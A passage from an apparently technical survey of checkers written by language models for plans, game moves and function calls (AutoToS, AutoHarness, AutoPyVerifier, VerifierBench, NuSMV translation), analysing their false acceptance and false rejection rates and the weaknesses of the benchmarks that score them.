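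For the same reason, the researchers checked every solution with a separate validator. In Blocksworld and Sokoban they translated the plan into PDDL and ran VAL. In Game of 24 their own program checked that each move was valid and that the last state was [24], which are the same checks the two generated functions would perform as a verifier. A score of 100% therefore means that human-written checkers accepted every plan. These domains already had such checkers or were simple enough to write one quickly. In a domain without one, the user could not tell 73% accuracy from 100%.

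As with PDDLCoder's files, even a perfect score is only indirect evidence of how well the functions would verify plans, because it comes from one plan per problem. The evidence is stronger in Blocksworld and Sokoban, where plans must be as short as possible. A function that allows illegal shortcuts will often produce a plan that VAL rejects, and one that forbids useful moves will often produce a plan that is too long. A function that gets all 502 Blocksworld problems right has probably avoided both errors many times, though only on small problems. The eleven easy Sokoban problems are a weaker test. Neither study ran the generated functions on plans from another source, so the functions' false acceptance and false rejection rates are unknown.

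A proof would cover every state instead of a sample. Pereira and colleagues use both testing and proof for the functions that guide a search. They run the functions on training tasks to measure how useful they are, and use a proof checker to establish that the functions never overestimate the remaining cost.

### Who writes the tests

In Cao and colleagues' 2025 summary of AutoToS, a human expert produces the unit tests. In the 2026 paper, the researchers say a language model could write them instead, but for their experiments they took the test cases from existing problems or made them up. They leave for future work the question of whether a model can write the partial soundness tests. They also assume a person has already decided how to represent a state.

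The tests required little human effort. Blocksworld needed two example states for each kind of test, and Sokoban needed three. Cao and colleagues note that a person can supply these without being able to debug code, which is an advantage over Thought of Search. But someone still had to think of the Sokoban invariant, and without it two of the five models produced useless code that passed every test.

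Current models have little trouble producing tests. In *Case study* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a well-known set of exercises in the programming language Prolog. It wrote the programs and test files easily but had more difficulty proving properties of the programs. The researchers checked the code and tests themselves before moving on to the proofs.

If the same model writes the rules and the tests, whether the tests catch an error depends on why the model made it. Llama 3.1 70B's Sokoban error looks like a slip, because the prompt contained the right definition. A model that makes such a slip in one function might still write, when asked for an invariant, that two stones can't share a square, and its tests would then catch the error. But if a model consistently treats [24, 1] as a solution, its goal test and its unit test will contain the same mistake, so the unit test will pass.

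A wrong test can also lead the model to break correct code. If a person corrected the goal test but left the model's wrong unit test in place, AutoToS would report the correct function as faulty and ask the model to change it. One of the human-written tests could cause a milder version of this problem. The check for PrOntoQA requires every move to add exactly one new fact. GPT-4 wrote a successor function for Thought of Search that answered all 4,000 questions correctly, but it would fail this check whenever it applied the same rule twice, because the second application adds nothing.

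A person who lets a model write both the code and the tests should therefore read the tests first. They are shorter, and their mistakes are easier to see. Anyone who knows the game can tell, for example, that [24, 1] is unfinished. Missing tests are harder to notice. In Sokoban, it would have helped to list a few illegal moves that the successor function must not return, such as pushing a stone into another stone. AutoToS has a place for such a list only in the optional check.

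## Games: move checkers corrected by the environment

For the search puzzles, people supplied the unit tests used to correct the generated rules. Computer games don't need people to supply tests, because the game program already accepts or rejects every move a player tries. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used these responses to correct move checkers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models from 2025. The finished checkers then filtered the same model's moves.

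### Losing by illegal moves

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's competition platform, held a chess tournament for language models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the models received no list of legal moves and could not use a chess program. A model that tried an illegal move got three retries, and forfeited the game if they all failed. According to the Chess.com report *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, more games ended in checkmate than in a forfeit in only one match. Lou and colleagues attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition to illegal moves.

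Programmers usually prevent this with a *harness*, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes as a framework that connects a model to the game and enforces the rules. Each game needs a new harness, so Lou and colleagues had the model write it.

### Two functions and one missing rule

Gemini writes two Python functions. `is_legal_action` takes a move and the board as text, and returns true or false. `propose_action` takes the board and returns a move that should be legal.

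During training the code plays without the language model. `propose_action` picks each move, and the game accepts or rejects it. Ten copies of the game run in parallel for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops at the first illegal move or crash. AutoHarness then sends up to five of the failures to Gemini, together with the code, and asks for a revision. The kind of failure determines which function Gemini has to revise:

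| Checker's verdict | Game's verdict | What Gemini revises |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Illegal | Both functions |
| Illegal | Illegal | `propose_action` only |
| Legal | Legal | Nothing |
| Illegal | Legal | No rule given |

The last row is a false rejection. Only illegal moves and crashes count as failures, so a checker that rejects a legal move produces no error message.

In real play, Gemini chooses the moves itself. If `is_legal_action` rejects a move, Gemini gets a new prompt warning that the move was illegal, and tries again. If the rejection was wrong, Gemini has to give up a legal move that may have been its best.

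### Choosing which version to revise

Each revision adds a new version of the code, and any version can be revised again. Always revising the best one is risky, because it may contain a mistake that Gemini keeps failing to fix. AutoHarness chooses which version to revise by *Thompson sampling*, following a method that Tang, Hu and colleagues developed for program repair in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024).

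The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every version and revises the version with the highest draw. The draws come from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

The average draw is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N), where h is the version's score, N is the number of times Gemini has revised it without success, and C sets how much the score matters. In AutoHarness, the score is the share of moves that were legal, and C is 1.

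Suppose one version makes 90% legal moves, but six attempts to improve it have failed. Its average draw is 1.9/9, or 0.21. Another version makes only 40% legal moves, but Gemini has never tried to revise it. Its average draw is 1.4/3, or 0.47, so Gemini will usually revise it next. Because the draws are random, the first version may still be chosen. Tang and colleagues found that choosing this way took about half as many model calls as other search methods on hard programming problems, but no fewer on easy ones.

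### Results

Lou and colleagues used 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text games, leaving out nine in which players talk freely. Many of the 145 are variants of each other. Thirteen are versions of Pig Dice, in which a player only decides whether to roll again, and each took a single search step. In some games the researchers deleted the list of available moves from the board text because the code could otherwise have copied it.

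On new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games. For the 32 games in which the researchers later held matches, the search took 14.5 steps on average, and 19 of them took fewer than ten. Chess took the most steps, 64. Two other versions of chess took 19 and 16, so luck probably accounts for part of the 64.

In two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the checker. Two thirds of the gain over plain Flash came from Peg Jump and Rush Hour, where 32% and 18% of plain Flash's moves were illegal. The lead over Pro is weaker evidence for the checker, because a quarter of it came from Blackjack, where Pro made no illegal moves, and 20 matches per game are too few to rule out luck.

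Newer models need this kind of filter less. GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting made illegal moves in only two of the same 16 one-player games, although 22% of its moves in Peg Jump were still illegal. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports a large improvement at chess from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

### What the 100% counts

The 100% is the share of moves played in the test runs that were legal, so it reflects only false acceptances. A chess game opens with 20 legal moves, 16 by pawns and four by knights. A checker that accepted only the pawn moves would score 100% despite a false rejection rate of 20%. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a false rejection rate for any game.

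Even as a measure of soundness, the figure holds only for the moves tested. Lou and colleagues write that the harness prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games, but their appendix gives lower legal-move rates for some of the one-player matches. With the checker in place, the rate was below 100% in seven of 16 games. In Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4% of the moves were still illegal, and in Rush Hour, 2.8% were.

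The most likely reason is that the moves came from a different source, `propose_action`, in training and apparently in the test runs. A function that has learned to propose legal moves rarely makes the odd mistakes that a language model makes, so training included few of them for the checker to catch. The researchers also trained a version in which code picks every move without the language model, and all its moves were legal in all 16 games. Another possible cause is a retry limit that let a rejected move through, but the paper doesn't mention one.

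The match results are some evidence against frequent false rejections. With the checker, Flash's average reward rose or stayed the same in 15 of the 16 one-player games, which would be unlikely if the checkers refused most good moves. The exception was Bandit, a game of choosing between options with unknown payoffs, where the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208. A checker that refused some of the options could cause this drop, but so could bad luck. A checker that wrongly refused one rare kind of move would hardly affect these averages.

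### Castling

Castling is a good candidate for such a move. The king and a rook move in the same turn, and among other conditions, neither may have moved before. The board text printed in the paper shows where the pieces are but not whether they have moved. Suppose the king and rook stand on their original squares with nothing between them. The player may castle if neither piece has moved, but not if the king has moved away and returned. If the text is identical in both cases, `is_legal_action` has to return the same answer for both, and will be wrong in one of them.

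In AutoHarness, an error message follows when the checker accepts an illegal castling move and the code tries it, but not when the checker rejects a legal one. Training therefore favours a checker that always rejects castling, which would score 100% even though it blocks legal moves. The same problem arises with en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has advanced two squares, but only on the very next turn. PettingZoo, a library of game environments, supplies castling rights separately from the positions of the pieces.

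It is unknown whether Gemini's chess checker has this fault. The published code finds the king and works out which squares are under attack, but omits the part that would handle castling. The board text may also include earlier moves once a game is under way.

False rejections would be easy to measure in chess. TextArena's original board text lists every valid move. Lou and colleagues had good reason to hide this list from the code, but they could have used it afterwards to test the checker, by passing it each listed move and counting how many it rejected.

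Chess programmers do something similar when they count every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth and compare the total with a known figure. In the forum thread *Get MoveGen errorfree*, Saturnus23 reported that a program found 4,865,351 sequences of five turns instead of 4,865,609. Another user recognised the difference, 258, as the number of en passant captures. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would have had a 59% chance of containing none of the 258.

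### Simulators of whole games

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used a test that should catch missing moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simulator of each game, including the effects of moves, the scoring, and a function that lists every legal move. The unit tests were generated automatically from five recorded games. Because the recordings included the legal moves at each step, a function that omitted castling would fail the test in any recorded position where castling was legal. Lou and colleagues consider a full simulator more work than many games need. Their method also needs less information, only a verdict on each attempted move, but it therefore learns nothing about legal moves that are never attempted.

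In the five games without hidden information, the simulators passed all the tests. On 10,000 new steps, they were right every time in four of the games and 99.9% of the time in backgammon. The simulator for gin rummy, which has hidden cards and a complicated scoring phase, did much worse. After 500 model calls, it was right on 75% of new steps in one version of the experiment and 82% in another.

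The errors in the gin rummy simulator mattered much more against a stronger opponent. An agent that planned with the simulator forfeited 4% to 13% of its games against a player making random moves, and 94% against an opponent that planned with the correct rules. It forfeited by crashing or attempting an illegal move. Stronger play may have led to positions that the simulator handled badly. Testing only against random players would have made the simulator look far more reliable than it was.

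Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured this effect for a single rule. The game was a small chess variant from the 2025 study with an added rule that if it lasts 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, a test on N such games misses it completely with probability

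(1 − r)^N

For r = 2.5% and 40 games, that is about 36%.

GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 simulators from a description that omitted the rule. Nine of them passed the test with 100% accuracy, all in runs where the rule had not come up in the sample. A planner using these nine scored 34.5% against an opponent with the correct rules, where an even match would give about 50%. With the full description, all 20 simulators passed and the planner scored 47.1%.

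The model did not add the missing rule when shown more examples of it. Better test games did help expose a fault in a function for another game, which Aguilar Martín built by hand. The function passed a test of 2,000 random games but failed when a competent player supplied one of the 2,000. For a chess checker, the equivalent would be to include games in which good players castle.

### Verdicts before a plan is carried out

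The verdicts in these experiments require no extra work because people have already written the rules of each game as a program. A generated checker is useful there only because the player can't consult that program before moving. The game also restarts after every mistake, so AutoHarness can collect thousands of verdicts in one round of training.

Some software tasks come close to this. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents proposed changes to their own harnesses on three benchmarks that, like the games, are scored automatically. They kept a change only if it passed regression tests, which check that nothing that worked before has broken. On every benchmark, the final harnesses raised all three models' success rates on tasks not used in the process.

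Travellers seldom learn whether a plan works before they take the trip. A booking site will reject a room that is sold out, but it will accept one that exceeds the traveller's budget or is two hours from the station. Someone who orders the wrong replacement part finds out when it arrives. A patient may take two drugs for weeks before an interaction causes symptoms, and the doctor may not connect the symptoms with the medication schedule. Nobody can run thousands of trials of such plans to correct a checker.

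Carrying out plans also reveals only the errors where a checker accepts a bad plan. A traveller eventually notices a bad trip, but if the checker rejects a good one, the traveller books something else and never learns that the first plan would have worked. A developer could correct the checker using a simulated booking system, but the checker would then pick up that system's mistakes too. The other option is to collect labelled examples, which are outputs that someone has already marked as good or bad. These can include good outputs that a checker would wrongly reject.

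## Function calls and other outputs: checkers fitted to labelled examples

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had language models write checkers in Python and revise them using outputs already labelled right or wrong. The research company Megagon Labs released the study in April. The study scores each model's first attempt, whereas the claim that GPT-4-Turbo's travel critics needed few changes was made without figures.

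### The labelled outputs

The method needs a list of tasks, an output for each task, and a label of 1 if the output is right or 0 if it is wrong. The software's download page, PyPI's *AutoPyVerifier*, gives the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. An output with the roots 2 and 3 is labelled 1, and an output with the roots 1 and 6 is labelled 0.

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to planning of the four benchmarks in the study. It contains 1,000 travel requests that a model must answer through *function calls*, which are structured messages to an outside service such as a hotel search. A request takes about five calls on average, and later calls often depend on earlier results, as when a hotel search needs a location code that a previous call returned. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used 240 requests that each involve several services. GPT-4.1 got 148 of them (61.7%)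 right.

The other benchmarks were AIME (60 problems from a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (182 programming problems) and IFBench (300 tests of whether a model follows precise instructions, such as putting each word on a new line). GPT-4.1 produced the outputs for all four.

### The search

The model first writes up to three sets of checks. Each check is a Python function that returns true or false for one property of the output, and an output normally has to pass every check in the set. The program then runs each set on the labelled outputs and picks one to revise. In a first prompt, the model receives that set's code with up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections, chosen at random, and has to diagnose the loopholes and excessive restrictions. In response to a second prompt, it writes up to three revised sets. The program scores these and repeats the cycle 20 times. The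 finished sets contain between one and six functions.

The main measure of quality is *F1*, which combines both kinds of error in one number. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the documentation of a standard Python library, gives a formula that amounts to

F1 = 2A / (2A + false acceptances + false rejections)

where A is the number of good outputs that the checker accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are good, and a checker accepts 45 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. It has made 10 false acceptances and 15 false rejections, so F1 is 90/115, or 78.3%.

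A common variant also calculates F1 for the bad outputs, counting correct rejections in place of A, and averages the two scores. Here the checker correctly rejects 30 bad outputs, so its F1 for bad outputs is 60/85, or 70.6%, and the average is 74.4%. A useless checker that rejects all 100 outputs would have a plain F1 of zero but an average of 28.6%.

To decide which set to revise next, AutoPyVerifier gives each set a score:

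F1 + α·√(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β·(number of functions) + γ·(1 if feasible, otherwise 0)

T is the number of revisions so far and t is the number of those that started from this set, so the second term favours sets the model has rarely revised. A set is feasible if it accepts more than half of the good outputs and rejects more than half of the bad ones. The weights α, β and γ can each be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

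Suppose all three weights are 0.1 and the search has made 20 revisions. A feasible set of four functions with an F1 of 0.80, already revised five times, scores 0.57. A feasible set of two functions with an F1 of 0.60 that the model has never revised scores 0.67, so the search picks the set with the lower F1. The size penalty is large. Even at the lowest weight, an extra function lowers the score unless it raises F1 by at least ten points. The penalty applies only during the search, and the final choice is the set with the highest F1, with size used only to break ties.

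### First attempts and finished checkers

The table gives F1, times 100, for the first attempt and the finished checker.

| Model writing the checks | ComplexFuncBench | LiveCodeBench | AIME | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 → 62.4 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 56.6 → 73.8 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
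| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 47.9 → 84.9 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 38.8 → 51.5 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 39.5 → 59.1 |
| *Rejecting everything* | *27.7* | *37.9* | *38.8* | *39.5* |

On ComplexFuncBench, the search raised GPT-5.4's score by 55 points, the largest gain in the study. Gemini-3.1 Pro's finished checks were wrong about roughly eight of the 240 outputs.

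The last row, which isn't in the paper, follows from GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark if F1 is the averaged version. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't say which version they used, but the scores match the averaged one too often for coincidence. Eight of the 20 first attempts score within 0.1 points of a checker that rejects every output. Three more, all on IFBench, score lower, so 11 of the 20 do no better than rejecting everything. GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench scores barely higher than rejecting everything, and GPT-5.4 mini's 25.7 on IFBench is what a checker would score by *accepting* everything.

 

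A checker that scores the same as one that rejects everything did not necessarily reject everything itself, but its verdicts were no better by this measure. The comparison also affects how to interpret some gains. GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.8 points on IFBench, exactly what a checker would gain by switching from accepting everything to rejecting everything.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing on LiveCodeBench. The researchers ran the search with all 27 combinations of weights and reported the best run, so Haiku could write up to about 1,700 sets of checks, and none beat its first attempt. The paper gives no cause, but Haiku may have kept breaking the rules for the checks, which forbid compiling or running other code.

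### What the revision added

The appendix prints Gemini-3.1 Pro's first and finished checks for ComplexFuncBench. In plain words, they require the following:

| Requirement | First attempt (55.6) | Finished (96.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends with a written reply, not another call | Yes | Yes |
| A suitable call succeeded for each service the request mentions | Yes | Yes |
| The reply doesn't give up or ask for more information | No | Yes |
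| The reply doesn't come straight after a failed call | No | Yes |

Suppose a hotel search succeeds, a call for the list of rooms fails, and the model recommends a room anyway. The first version can accept the recommendation because a hotel call succeeded. The finished version rejects it because it came after an error.

None of the finished checks compares a date, a city or a price with the request, although Zhong and colleagues found that wrong values in calls cause a large share of errors. The high score probably comes from how the benchmark responds to calls. Its grader compares each call with correct calls that people have recorded. The model then receives the recorded response if its call matches, and a fixed error message if it doesn't. The generated checks treat a call as successful unless the response contains "problem with your api call", which is almost certainly that message. They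 can detect a wrong date without examining the date, because the grader has already marked the call as wrong.

If the traveller asked for 21 May and the model searched for 12 May, a real booking service would return rooms for 12 May without an error, and all four checks could pass. So the 96.4 is a poor guide to how the checks would perform outside the benchmark.

Some of GPT-5.4's finished checks also depend on information from outside their own code. Its AIME checker compares the output's answer with a field called `reference_answer`, and its LiveCodeBench checker uses the number of sample tests the program passed. Under AutoPyVerifier's prompts, a language model fills in such fields. The paper doesn't specify where the reference answers came from. If they came from the data, the checker was given the solution. If the language model worked them out, the verdict comes mostly from direct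 judging, followed by a short comparison in Python.

### The same tasks twice

All the scores so far come from the labelled outputs that guided the search. To test whether the checks were fitted too closely to GPT-4.1's outputs, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran them unchanged on a weaker model's outputs for the same tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Several finished checkers did almost as well as before. Gemini-3.1 Pro's IFBench score went from 81.5 to 79.5, and GPT-5.4's LiveCodeBench score from 79.6 to 78.7. The ComplexFuncBench results were much more mixed:

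| Model writing the checks | Finished, GPT-4.1's outputs | First attempt, Flash-Lite's outputs | Finished, Flash-Lite's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4 | 49.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 23.7 | 74.3 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 84.9 | 49.7 | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

The repeated score of 49.7 is what a checker gets by rejecting everything when three of the 240 outputs are good. Flash-Lite therefore seems to have got only about three requests right, and GPT-5.4's checks seem to have rejected those three along with the rest. Gemini-3.1 Pro's 74.3 is close to the score for accepting all three good outputs and six bad ones. If so, only a third of the outputs it accepted were right, and the gap between the two models comes from how they treated three outputs. That gap may therefore not show that GPT-5.4 had overfitted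 and Gemini-3.1 Pro had not.

Testing the checks on another model's answers can reveal overfitting to GPT-4.1's style of answering, but not to the wording of the tasks, because the tasks are the same. The study doesn't test the checks on new tasks.

The printed code suggests that the checks may rely too much on exact wording. Gemini-3.1 Pro's ComplexFuncBench checks use a list of phrases to identify what the traveller wants. If a request contains "stay at", for example, the checks require a successful hotel search whenever one is available. They would reject a good answer to "We'll stay at my sister's and need a taxi from the airport." A request for "somewhere to sleep" matches no phrase, so the checks don't require a hotel search. They also reject any reply that contains "couldn't find", even if it honestly says there was no direct flight and offers a good connection instead. The IFBench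 checks similarly look for instructions such as "Write each word on a new line", and could miss the same instruction in other words.

Zhong and colleagues wrote 100 requests in detail and made ten versions of each by changing places and other particulars, so the ten share a sequence of calls. Holding back some of the 240 requests at random would therefore be a weak remedy, because the search would still use close variants of most test requests. A fair test would hold back all versions of a request together.

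The researchers also let GPT-4.1 use the best checks as a tool to test its draft answers, again on the tasks used in the search. With the tool, it solved 155 IFBench tasks instead of 104, but only 152 ComplexFuncBench requests instead of 148, a difference that could easily be luck.

### Checkers written without labels

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, also found that many unrevised checkers reject everything. It gave 19 models 222 tasks and asked them to write a separate checker for each task. The models could explore the task and try out their checkers on their own solutions, but they saw no labels. The study then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

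The tasks fall into three groups. Tool-call tasks require calling the right functions with the right values. State tasks require a series of actions that leaves an environment, such as a shop's order system, in the right condition, so they are the most like plans. Code tasks require repairing a program. Each cell gives the share of good solutions accepted, then the share of bad solutions rejected.

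| Model | Tool calls | State | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 92.8% / 90.2% | 31.0% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.1% / 75.9% | 41.2% / 93.3% | 63.4% / 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.2% / 80.6% | 38.6% / 77.9% | 79.5% / 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.5% / 98.7% | 23.0% / 93.1% | 54.5% / 95.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 73.7% / 83.9% | 49.0% / 81.7% | 40.0% / 81.4% |

On state tasks, none of the 19 models wrote checkers that accepted even half of the good solutions. An accepted solution is still likely to be good. If 40% of proposed solutions are good, GPT-6-astra's rates imply that about 92% of the accepted ones are. But a planner that relied on these checkers would discard more than two thirds of its good solutions.

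The false rejections are concentrated in a minority of checkers. In one extra run with GPT-6-astra, 123 of the 222 checkers accepted every good solution, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Testing each checker on a single solution known to be right would have exposed all 76.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements that the model had invented. In a banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the rules allowed, so its checker rejected all nine good solutions. In a retail task, it identified office items with a list of keywords that omitted headphones, and its checker again rejected every good solution. In eight of the 16 faulty checkers that the researchers examined, the model's own tests used only solutions that the invented requirement happened to allow. In the other eight, the model submitted the checker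 even though no good solution had ever passed. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common each cause is.

The opposite error is more common in an earlier system, VeriMAP. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 divided a problem into steps and wrote checks for each step's result, some in Python and some as instructions for a language model. The smaller GPT-4o-mini carried out the steps, with retries and new plans when a check failed.

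Xu and colleagues report rates of false positives and false negatives but don't state the denominator. The rates appear to be shares of all tasks, because on two benchmarks the false positive rate and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%. If so, VeriMAP solved 206 of 500 olympiad mathematics problems, and its checks passed 201 of the right answers and 277 of the 294 wrong ones. Only 42% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 41% of all answers. On 74 hard programming tasks, the checks passed 14 of 30 right answers and 17 of 44 wrong ones, so 45% of the accepted answers were right.

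These figures show that a final approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. They don't measure the checks' false acceptance rate on fresh answers, because the system retried after each rejection, as GPT-4's Blocksworld loop did. The checks still helped, since VeriMAP solved 41% of the olympiad problems, compared with 29% for a version with generic checks by a language model.

None of these three studies had a model write one checker for a whole planning domain and then ran that checker on labelled plans without revising it. Ramani and colleagues used labelled plans, but they had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate each plan separately.

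### Where the labels come from

To use AutoPyVerifier, someone must already be able to tell good outputs from bad. For AIME, this takes only a list of answers. For ComplexFuncBench, trained annotators had to work out the shortest correct sequence of calls for each of the 100 original requests, and other annotators filled in the details for the remaining 900. GPT-4o also helps grade the outputs by deciding whether two differently worded calls mean the same thing. If GPT-4o makes a mistake, the search will adjust the checks to reproduce that mistake.

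Programs that supply labels can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the source material. In 35 of those 45, the benchmark's own checker counted skipped tests as passes.

Labelled examples are most useful when people can label outputs, but only slowly. A travel agent could mark 240 old itineraries as good or bad, and a checker fitted to those labels could then check thousands of new ones. The set would need plenty of both kinds, because if only three of the 240 were good, a checker could reject everything and still be right about 99% of the time.

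The agent would also have to keep some itineraries out of the search to test the resulting checker. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 20 bad plans, and a 5% chance on a test of 60. Even a developer who writes the checker without labels needs a test set like this to measure its error rates.

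## Plans translated for a model checker

A developer without labelled examples can leave the checking to an established program and use the language model only to translate. One option is a *model checker*, which engineers have long used to search hardware and software designs for faults. The language model rewrites the plan and its requirements in the checker's notation. As with VAL and its PDDL files, a wrong verdict almost always comes from the translation, not the checker.

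### Rules about order

Many requirements concern the order of events, and *linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a common notation for them. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, use three:

- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later step.
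- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does become true.

"The door is eventually locked" is simply

F locked

and "never enter the room before knocking" is

(¬enter U knock) ∨ G ¬enter

The first half of this formula forbids entering until someone has knocked. The second half covers plans in which nobody enters. Without it, the formula would require a knock in every plan, and the checker would reject a plan to stay outside without knocking.

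The formula F locked also accepts a plan that locks the door at noon and unlocks it at one. If the door has to stay locked, the correct formula is F G locked.

### Searching for a violation

The plan becomes a *Kripke structure*, which consists of states, one or more of which are starting states, the possible transitions between states, and a label on each state listing the facts true there. For the plan "knock, enter, lock the door", the structure has a starting state with an empty label, then states labelled "knock", "enter" and "locked". LTL describes endless sequences, so the last state leads back to itself.

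The model checker looks for a path through the structure that breaks the formula and, if it finds one, returns it as a *counterexample*. For the plan "enter, lock the door", the counterexample goes from the starting state straight to "enter". This identifies the step that broke the rule, so a critic can pass the counterexample to the planner.

A plan with a fixed sequence of steps has only one path, so there is little to search. Model checking is more useful when a plan branches. If the plan is to knock only when the light is on but enter either way, the checker explores both cases and returns the one where the light is off and the plan enters without knocking.

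NuSMV, a widely used model checker, can turn the search into a logic puzzle. To look for a violation of a formula φ within k steps, it asks whether any states s₀ to sₖ satisfy

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ)

In words, the path begins in a starting state, each step follows an allowed transition, and the path as a whole breaks the formula. Any solution to the puzzle is a counterexample. If there is no solution, no path of k steps breaks the formula. A longer path still might, so k has to be large enough to cover the whole plan.

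### GPT-5 as a translator

In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues at JPMorgan tested this approach on PlanBench, in the study where GPT-5 also judged plans directly. Each prompt contained one worked example and a PlanBench problem, which describes the actions, the starting situation, the goal and a plan in ordinary language. The model had to translate the whole problem for NuSMV.

Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and the starting situation sets the initial values. Each action becomes an update that takes effect only if its preconditions hold. The variable `stage` steps through the plan so that the actions run in order. The requirement is F(goal), which means that the goal must eventually hold. NuSMV then checks whether the plan is valid, and a file it can't parse counts as "unknown".

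The error rates below follow from the study's published percentages and leave out the unknowns.

| Method | Unknown | False acceptance | False rejection | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 96.3 |
| GPT-5, direct judging | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.6% | 40% | 54% | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o, direct judging | 0% | 3% | 32% | 80.0 |

Translation made both models less accurate. With GPT-4o it was almost useless, since 59% of the plans that passed were valid, compared with 58% of all plans in the test. With GPT-5, invalid plans rarely passed, but many valid ones didn't pass either. A system that treated every unknown result as a rejection would refuse about 13% of the valid plans. Translation also took about three times as long as direct judging.

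Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still worthwhile because a language model's own judgement comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies to the translated structure, which may differ from the plan. Dantas and colleagues, whose survey cites the F1 of 96.3%, point out that nobody verified whether GPT-5's structures had the same meaning as the plans. Ramani and colleagues found some structures that passed the check but did not fully reflect the plan.

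A test that compares only the verdicts can easily miss such faults. For example, a translation that leaves out every precondition would still score at least 58%, because it would give the right verdict on all the valid plans. Those plans reach the goal whether or not anything checks their preconditions.

The requirement F(goal) is slightly wrong for PlanBench, because it accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it. In the logistics example, the plan "load, drive, unload, load" brings the package to London and then puts it back on the truck. VAL would reject this plan because the goal is false at the end, but the plan satisfies F(goal) because the goal is true after the third step. The formula F(finished ∧ goal) would fix this.

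The conditional updates can cause a similar problem. If an action's preconditions fail, the update does nothing and the plan moves on to the next stage. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step could therefore pass unless the translation also requires every step to be possible. The false acceptance rate was 0.7%, so either the test contained few plans of these kinds or GPT-5 usually avoided the problem.

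### The hotel and the visa

Consider the requirement "book the hotel only after the visa is granted". It has the same form as the rule about knocking, so the right formula is

(¬book U visa) ∨ G ¬book

A language model could easily write this instead:

G (visa → F book)

This formula requires that whenever the visa is granted, the hotel booking follows at some point. It contains the right two events in the right order, but it doesn't restrict bookings made without a visa. If the visa is never granted, the "if" part is never true, so the plan satisfies the formula whatever else it does.

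The table compares the two formulas with a third, ¬book U visa, which omits the second half of the correct one. "Visa" and "book" are each true only at the step where that event happens.

| Plan | Right formula | G (visa → F book) | ¬book U visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, then hotel | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Hotel, and no visa | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Hotel, then visa | Reject | Reject | Reject |
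| Hotel, then visa, then a second hotel | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Visa, and no hotel | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
| Neither | Accept | Accept | Reject (wrong) |

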